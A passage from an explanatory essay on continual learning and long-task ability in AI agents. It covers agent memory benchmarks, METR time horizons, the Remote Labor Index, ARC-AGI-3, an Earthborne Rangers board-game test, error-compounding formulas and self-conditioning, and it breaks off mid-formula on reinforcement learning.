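With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full history scored 7 points higher than the notepad, but most of that gap came from poker. Without any memory, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds over the 120 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). With a full history it won 340, and with a notepad only 115. The opponent changed four times, so notes about one opponent's habits may have misled the model about the next. On the other five tasks, the paper's scores average to a gain of about 30 percent for the full history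 and 27 percent for the notepad. On sales forecasting, the notepad had the highest score of any system.

The test is also short enough to favor keeping a full history. Its sequences of 12 to 120 problems mostly fit in a modern context window, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to discard. An agent that had worked at the bookkeeper's firm for a few years would have to. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments can run much longer than their sequences.

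### Wrong beliefs that persist

Systems in the benchmark commonly fail by reaching a wrong conclusion early and keeping it despite feedback that their answers are incorrect. A frozen model is vulnerable to this because its own mistakes become part of its input. If it has wrongly written "the financial year starts in January" in its notes, every later answer relies on that sentence until something prompts the model to correct it.

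Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In one sales forecasting run, an agent scored 0.945 out of 1 and decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. Its next forecast was flat, at about 230 a year for five years. This scored 0.936, and the agent decided it had predicted too few. It then forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The agent was reacting to the latest score each time, although it had years of sales data to draw on.

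Another agent failed to use evidence that was already in its notes, so better storage would not have fixed its mistake. It was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients, and the fifteenth dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had measured those variables, but the agent decided that the 28 groups came "from a different study schema" and gave all of them the same three survival probabilities. It scored 0.005, where a perfect answer would earn about 0.16.

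### Scores for newer models

These scores come from models that are no longer the leading ones. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. The leaderboard had no scores for any version of Claude Fable or for OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

In its 9 June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported a different test of memory, in which Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 played *Slay the Spire*, a card game where the player builds a deck during each attempt. Access to stored files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models make better use of their own notes, but the test covered only one game, and the announcement doesn't include the underlying scores.

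In Continual Learning Bench, stronger models did not reliably learn more. With a full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the larger Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *ContinualSkillBench*, an August 2026 test with 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains, experience also generally helped, but the amount varied a lot between models and domains.

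### Stability and adaptation

Two systems can achieve the same gain in different ways. Most tasks in Continual Learning Bench change partway through, for instance when the system faces a new poker opponent. Asawa and colleagues use these changes to split each system's total gain into two parts, stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the system has only older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once the system has had feedback under the new conditions.

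Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable, but adapted less well to new information. The full history and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with a full history had almost no stability, so they had to relearn nearly everything whenever conditions changed.

*SEA-Eval* (2026) found a similar trade-off among agents that rewrite their own memory and skills. The agent that learned most aggressively improved the most, but it became unreliable when transferring what it had learned, because it depended on retrieving the right memories. Claude Code learned less but was steadier, and it was the only agent that kept improving at familiar tasks after doing unrelated ones in between.

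Memory can help an agent with later tasks only if they can reuse something from earlier ones, and many tests don't control for this. AgentCL, a framework that Shu and colleagues published in 2026, controls for it with two kinds of task sequence. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the framework covers coding, online research and reasoning about language. One kind of sequence is designed so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier ones, while the other has no such guarantee. A memory that helps only in the first kind is working as it should. If it lowers scores in the second, the agent is applying old lessons where they don't belong.

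Shu and colleagues also built a diagnostic memory that separately stores records of past interactions, general insights, and skills. It filters out unreliable experiences before making the rest permanent. This addresses the problem of early wrong beliefs, but the difficulty becomes choosing how strict the filter should be. A stricter filter keeps the memory stable and lets fewer errors accumulate, but it slows adaptation and may reject a correction that is surprising but true.

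### Changing the text or changing the weights

Continual Learning Bench has so far tested only systems with frozen weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Harrington and colleagues ran the same tests on methods that keep the weights frozen and methods that change them, using Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GEPA and ACE changed only the text the model saw. Two methods used supervised learning, through ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation, and two used reinforcement learning. The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compressed information into small add-ons or temporary weight changes.

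On the sequence of new domains, the prompt methods learned quickly but then forgot what they had learned. GEPA improved the model's finance score by almost 40 percent, but after the biology stage the score had fallen nearly to its starting level. The model's weights hadn't changed, but its instructions had been rewritten for biology, and it was still using them to answer finance questions. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. The compression methods forgot less than the prompt methods but didn't learn much.

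This kind of forgetting is easier to prevent than forgetting in the weights. A developer could save the finance instructions and reload them for finance questions, as long as the system can recognize those questions. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes what can happen when all tasks share one memory. A coding agent learns a rule for fixing errors at the limits of a range, and the rule later appears in its instructions for sorting problems.

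The methods ranked differently when facts changed. Harrington and colleagues used F1, which scores agreement with the correct answer from 0 to 1. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 after the last update, by writing the new facts into its instructions, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA selected its instructions by testing them only on changed facts, so the tests could not detect this drop.

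Self-distillation did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. In this comparison, the teacher was the model from the previous stage, so training pulled the new model towards the previous model's answers, which helps when those answers are right. Shenfeld and colleagues' original version gives the teacher an expert's answer and might have handled new facts better.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, best balanced learning changed facts with retaining unchanged ones. Its score on changed facts rose by up to 6.2 points, the most of any method that changed weights, and it was the only such method whose score on unchanged facts didn't move in the opposite direction. But no method did well in absolute terms, and the comparison left out retrieval, the most obvious remedy for an outdated fact, since a system can look up the current Wikipedia page without having to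 overwrite what it learned before.

GRPO did badly at predicting share prices from annual reports. A report's wording is a weak guide to the company's share price over the next month, so predictions often turn out right or wrong regardless of how good the reasoning was. GRPO reinforced some of the bad reasoning, and its accuracy fell on both past and future years. ACE fitted past years but not future ones. GEPA's instructions filled up with generic advice about financial analysis. With self-distillation, accuracy on years the model had not yet trained on rose from around 50 percent to about 62 percent. The 62 percent figure is less reliable than it looks because the data end in 2020 and the later averages cover very few future years.

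Prompting did better on the sequences of email actions. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step sequences from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40 percent. The two gains can't be compared directly because the models were different. By ten steps, every version failed almost completely.

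These results may understate how much notes can help the best current systems. Prompt methods rely on the model to understand and follow what it reads, and Qwen3-8B is a small model that ran without written-out reasoning. Harrington and colleagues caution that the methods could compare differently on larger models.

### What notes can and cannot handle

Notes work best for lessons that fit in a sentence and apply in situations the model can recognise, such as the fact that the bookkeeper's firm starts its financial year in April. If the firm moves the start to January, the assistant can replace the sentence and the bookkeeper can read the new one to check it, which is easier than inspecting a model's weights. Notes also suit the layout of a database or a code project, although these notes need a way to expire.

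Patterns spread thinly over many examples are harder to learn from notes. No single annual report contains the lesson about share prices, so an agent that writes a note after each one mostly records noise. It can do better if the data are numerical and it can write programs. In the sales forecasting task, the agent's files carry over from year to year, so it can save past sales and fit a statistical model to them. The three systems using Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured between 65 and 75 percent of the available improvement on this task, their largest gains on any task. The learning still took place outside the neural network, in the statistical model rather than in written advice.

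Notes seem least suited to teaching broad new skills. A page of advice can prompt a model to use an ability it already has, but it is a poor substitute for practice at something the model can't yet do. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes today's agent memory as "the fast-learning half waiting for its slow-learning complement." On this view, notes would supply the material for later training, and someone would still have to work out which experiences to train on.

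There is little direct evidence that training on the same experience would do better. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that updates an agent's weights while it works, replaying stored attempts because each real situation occurs only once. Weight updates helped more with future tasks and caused less forgetting than in-context learning did, but the test used a single adversarial task. Asawa and colleagues say they want to add weight-updating methods to Continual Learning Bench, which would show whether training can recover the three-quarters of the available improvement that the best system missed.

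## What zero-shot performance on long tasks means and how it is measured

What a system learns from earlier tasks helps only on later tasks that resemble them. On a task unlike any it has seen, the system has to rely on zero-shot ability. The meaning of "zero-shot" has changed since researchers coined the term.

### From unseen animals to unseen tasks

The term "zero-shot" comes from research on classifiers that could recognise kinds of things missing from their training data. Hugo Larochelle and colleagues called this "zero-data learning" in 2008, and Mark Palatucci and colleagues called it "zero-shot learning" in 2009. That year, Christoph Lampert and colleagues described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as having stripes or living in water. They trained a system to detect the attributes in photographs of 40 of the animals, then tested it on photographs of the other 10, which it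 had to identify using only their attribute lists. It was right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

For a language model, a written instruction plays the role of the attribute list, which specified what the system should look for. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, would summarise an article if "TL;DR:" followed it, although nobody had trained it specifically to summarise. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 used "zero-shot" for any prompt that contained an instruction but no worked examples. The paper left open whether the model was learning the task from the prompt or recognising it from training.

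Lampert's team knew that its system had never trained on a labelled photograph of a giant panda, but leaving examples out of a GPT-3 prompt doesn't ensure that the model saw none in training. In 2021, researchers at Google partly restored the guarantee that the tested task was new. They fine-tuned a model to follow instructions using about 60 datasets, grouped by type of task, and left out every dataset of the type they were going to test.

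### Two readings of "long-term zero-shot learning"

People who argue that AI lacks an important ability sometimes call that ability "long-term zero-shot learning". The term is not established and can mean two things.

Zero-shot performance on a long task mainly means completing the task without having been trained on it. "Learning" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the agent doesn't have to retain anything after the task ends. An agent that spends three days repairing an unfamiliar program has to find out a lot about it, but the repair can succeed even if the agent forgets everything afterwards.

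The other meaning is continuing to handle new tasks long after training ended. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026, and the government changes a payroll tax rate in April. In May the bookkeeper asks for the month's payroll. The model knows how to calculate it, but uses the old rate unless someone supplies the new one or the model looks it up. Harrington and colleagues test for this kind of outdated knowledge using changed Wikipedia facts.

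A model can have either ability without the other. A model that can finish week-long projects when it is released will still slowly go out of date, and it may still be unable to finish such projects even if it is updated with the news every night. Staying current depends largely on retrieval and continual learning, so "zero-shot" from here on refers to the first ability, finishing long projects.

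### Why it is hard to show that a task is new

A task can be more or less new to a model. The model may have trained on the same task, perhaps with its answer. It may have trained on many tasks of the same kind with different details. Or it may have practised only the component skills, such as reading a table or writing a loop. Almost every task has some parts that the model has practised. The same is true for people, as when an architect with years of training designs an unfamiliar house.

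Outsiders usually can't tell how new a task is for a given model, because developers don't publish the trillions of tokens they train on. The practice environments that Patel described make novelty even harder to judge. A model trained in an Excel environment may do well with a new client's spreadsheet because it has built hundreds of similar ones. This is useful, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle work for which nobody had built an environment.

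Test designers mostly respond by keeping their tasks secret. This protects against memorised answers, but not against practice on similar tasks.

Four examples show how much depends on the details.

If a codebase was not on the public web before a model's training ended, fixing a bug in it is zero-shot with respect to that code. The task is still hardly ever zero-shot with respect to fixing bugs, because models are trained on that skill a great deal.

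An unfamiliar game can have new rules as well as new details, but only the first attempt at it is clearly zero-shot. By the tenth attempt, the player is relying on experience of that game, and a high score may be evidence of learning from earlier attempts.

A freelance project usually combines a familiar type of work with a new brief. The client expects one finished product, so the agent gets no practice runs. If the brief includes a sample of what the client wants, though, the task is no longer zero-shot in the GPT-3 sense.

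A month in a new job starts as a zero-shot task but stops being one within days. In week four, the bookkeeper's replacement would need to remember what she learned in week one, including which supplier always invoices late and when the financial year starts. A system without some form of continual learning would start each day without what it had learned on earlier days. Continual learning and zero-shot ability are therefore hard to separate in this case, which none of the four main tests of long or unfamiliar work covers.

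### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50 percent of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

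P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve. For the probability to be 0.8, β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If β is 0.6 (an invented value), t is h halved about 2.3 times, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of just over three hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 percent figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. For 99 percent, the same curve gives less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish that figure, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

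The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

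The human times are for someone new to the work. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time.

METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on each other. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. In METR's typical long task, an agent debugs a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem, and understanding that problem requires knowing what the agent has already tried.

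### The latest horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert. Two and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, which left too few harder ones to locate its limit precisely.

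In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them were eight hours or longer. METR had measured how long people take on just 5 of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from new tests that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with her 80th percentile at around 40 hours, so progress has been near the top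 of her range.

Models did worse when the work called for judgment. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

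### How far to trust the horizons

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

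Increasing the horizon tenfold is also harder from some starting points than from others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

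A more serious concern is that the horizons may not apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent success, the estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam inferred the METR-scale horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements, and this adds error. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of that size on its own. METR itself also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

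METR's horizon is therefore a good test of how long a task models can complete within a limited range of work, but a weaker test of whether they can handle unfamiliar tasks. Only about 15 percent of the tasks are public, so few answers can have leaked into training. But automatic checking makes software the easiest field to practise, and a private programming task may closely resemble thousands that a model has trained on.

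### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work covers a much wider range of skills. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation, video and data analysis. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

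The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

The projects took the freelancers a median of about 11 hours and an average of nearly 29, so the index tests fairly long work. However, it doesn't show how success depends on length, because an 11-hour animation may be harder for a model than a 40-hour spreadsheet. Its main strength as a test of novelty is its variety, since it would be difficult to prepare a model for everything from jewellery design to floor plans by practising on each. But the new briefs come from existing trades, and the rise in scores doesn't show how much models had practised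 those trades.

Using human judges also addresses one objection to METR's older tasks, since a client can reject a video that plays correctly but looks bad. Each project still comes with a complete brief and involves no further contact with the client, which makes it easier than many real commissions.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests how well a player handles novel tasks. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions, so the player must work out by experiment what the controls do, how the world behaves and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. Before the launch, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play them and recorded how many actions they took, as it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test measures both whether a player finishes and how efficiently it uses its actions. A model that tries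 everything until something works will need far more actions than a person.

Scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7, both from spring 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78 percent in early July and Claude Opus 5 30.16 percent two weeks later. In September the GPT-6 family reached 99.95 percent. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 percent and GPT-6.2 100 percent.

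GPT-6 Astra's results depended heavily on what it could keep between moves. In the standard set-up, it kept only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 percent. A second set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used OpenAI's own tools to condense long conversations, and its best score there was 99.9 percent. The gap was wider at low reasoning effort, with 17.5 percent in the standard set-up and 98.0 percent in the second. Both set-ups used the same weights, so a model that looks poor at unfamiliar tasks may be losing track of what it has already worked out.

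Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels when its reasoning was preserved. It often wrote down a game's rules in its own compact notation, with coordinates for the controls and an ordered plan of moves.

This is the strongest evidence that current models can deal with situations nobody has explained to them. However, developers have known the format since the launch and can build similar practice games. The hidden games differ in their mechanics, but a model may have practised exploring small grid worlds in general.

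ARC-AGI-3 is a much weaker test of performance on long tasks. Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each. A game can take an agent hundreds of moves, and later levels build on earlier ones, but an error wastes some moves rather than a week's work. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

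### A board game played ten times

The research group Epoch AI uses a longer game in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Models play the opening of a board game in which a ranger explores a wilderness and completes missions while managing fatigue and injuries. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it uses mostly cards, so a model that is bad at reading images isn't at much of a disadvantage. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

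A model plays the game ten times, using the first eight playthroughs to learn. Its score is the number of objectives it reaches in the better of the last two, out of 21 that it has to discover for itself. It has the rulebook and can keep notes, which are the only way to preserve specific details when the program condenses its history. Thirteen people completed the same exercise in the summer of 2026, and the best of them reached all 21 objectives.

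The ten-playthrough score measures learning on the job more than zero-shot ability. To separate the two, Epoch AI also ran models for only two playthroughs and told them to score as high as possible right away. That comes closer to a zero-shot test, and the difference between the two scores shows how much the extra practice helped. In the early experiments, it made no measurable difference. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the human median on average and occasionally match the best people.

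GPT-6 Astra's score jumped partly because the model learned to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's travel and fatigue. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning instead of one discovery, although finding an unexpected shortcut in an unfamiliar game is arguably a good example of zero-shot ability.

Generality Labs audited the benchmark in July and thought it was well made as a game, but said that it "frustrates and weakens itself" as a test of continual learning. Agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, so the auditors wanted the program to make agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

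Ten playthroughs take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, longer than most projects in the Remote Labor Index. By METR's standard, though, this is closer to a task of a few hours done ten times, because each game starts afresh and only the player's knowledge carries over. Epoch AI tests the first five in-game days of a campaign. A full campaign of 20 to 25 days would be a better test of long-range planning, because decisions carry over from one day to the next.

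## Why long unfamiliar tasks are hard

In most long tasks, an early mistake can still cause harm much later, so even a very reliable agent can struggle with them. In a full campaign of the game *Earthborne Rangers*, for example, a bad decision on day 2 can still hurt the player on day 20.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task. If the errors are independent of one another,

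P(success) = p^n.

An agent that is right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. To find the length it completes half the time, set p^n to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

This gives about 69 steps at 99 percent per-step accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent. Reducing the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long, though it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

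An agent can also repair its errors. If it fixes a fraction r of them in time, the rate of lasting errors is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, the rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the agent does as well as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time and never repairs its errors.

The agents studied so far repair fewer errors than that. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing the web or using office software. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52 percent, usually within a few steps. At that rate, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step would have a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 143 steps, compared with 69 steps if it never recovered. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46 percent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66 percent.

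Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60 percent of tasks. Agents that repaired only some completed 18 percent, no better than the 21 percent completed by agents that repaired none. This fits the assumption that one unrepaired error can ruin a task, although errors may also be easier to repair on easier tasks.

### Errors are neither constant nor independent

The formula assumes that every step is equally risky. Suppose instead that an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99 percent, so the formula predicts that it will complete 37 percent of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete all of the first half and 13 percent of the second, or 57 percent overall. For 200-step tasks, the formula predicts 13 percent, but the agent would complete 51 percent.

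*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated web services and found a gap like this. The models passed 93 percent of single subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates for 20 linked subtasks predicted 41 percent success, but the models achieved 74 percent, excluding two services with many chains that no model passed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. The chains were also shorter than "20 subtasks" suggests, since successful runs typically needed only 14 calls to the service. But errors also clustered, because a model that handled the early part of a service tended to handle the rest.

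Error rates can also differ between parts of the same task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps in each of 20 runs. It never miscounted the records, but its error rate in recognising records it had already seen rose about sixfold after step 200, partly because some repeats were now further apart.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives an even clearer example of errors that are not random. In its experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b had to calculate an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. With one provider, the model got the right answer in 21 of the 34 runs it finished, while another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced no answer. Seven long runs all failed and all skipped the same eight rounds,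 40 to 47 of the 64, a pattern that independent errors would not produce.

### The half-life of an AI agent

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to METR's time horizons, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person, its chance of completing a task of length t is

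P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is its 50 percent horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio closer to a quarter. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two.

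It fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but noted that the data combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve that one can write as

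P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, this is the half-life formula, and if k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task four times as long as its 50 percent horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds 20 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent under a constant failure rate. A person with the same horizon would succeed 31 percent of the time. Newer models had longer horizons, but k hardly changed.

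A lower k shortens the estimated horizons for very reliable work. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes, while k = 0.6 gives 50 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". He is right to be cautious, because the human value of k, taken literally, implies that people fail one in a hundred tasks lasting less than a tenth of a second.

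The results also don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR records whether an agent completes each task, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. If tasks vary in difficulty per minute, k can be below 1 even when the failure rate is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

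*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy step by step. Each model received a list that paired common words with numbers. At every turn, it was given one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it answered without written reasoning. At a steady 99 percent accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of its runs to contain a mistake.

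Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers to find out why accuracy fell over the course of a run. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the team inserted, the more mistakes the models made afterwards, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible to it. A plausible cause is that models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

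Written reasoning removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in their history were wrong as when they were correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single response. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent success, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432. If the p^n formula holds, they were about 99.99 and 99.95 percent accurate per number. That difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 complete a task five times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

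Later work suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, this lowered accuracy from 55 to 31 percent for Qwen3-32B, from 88 to 82 percent for GPT-5, and from 94 to 90 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Open models still did worse when they were told the solution was wrong. A flawed solution is probably harder to ignore than the old totals in the running-sum test, where a model could add everything up again.

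Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of work across several computer applications, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10 percent of those that took 137 to 163 minutes. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate chains of physical events. In one part of the test, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains, though its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program. Neither test altered the models' histories, so self-conditioning may not be the cause of these declines. The small losses of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that self-conditioning is weaker in the best models, but none of these studies ran the edited-history experiment on a GPT-6 or Claude Fable model.

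An agent needs some of its history, so deleting it isn't a general solution. Pai and Xian's model succeeded far less often when the program did not give the model's earlier reasoning back to it. A separate record of the important facts can help. When Serval added 10 to the ledger model's count partway through, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. With a reminder of the correct count before each message, it returned to that count within two steps.

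### One reward for a long piece of work

One might expect developers to solve these problems by training models on long tasks. Reinforcement learning gets harder as tasks get longer, however, because the reward often comes only at the end. If an agent succeeds with probability q, a pass or fail carries on average

−q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. This is one bit when q is 50 percent and 0.08 bits when q is 1 percent. The agent may write 100,000 tokens to earn that reward. In pretraining, the model would get an error signal from every one of those tokens.

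Since q shrinks with length, long tasks can leave an agent that is new to them with nothing to learn from. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 100-step task in 0.6 percent of attempts. GRPO and similar methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same task. With eight attempts, there is a 95 percent chance that all of them fail, which leaves no basis for preferring one over another.

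The reward also doesn't identify the steps that mattered. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning changes the weights in the direction

R · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), summed over all steps t,

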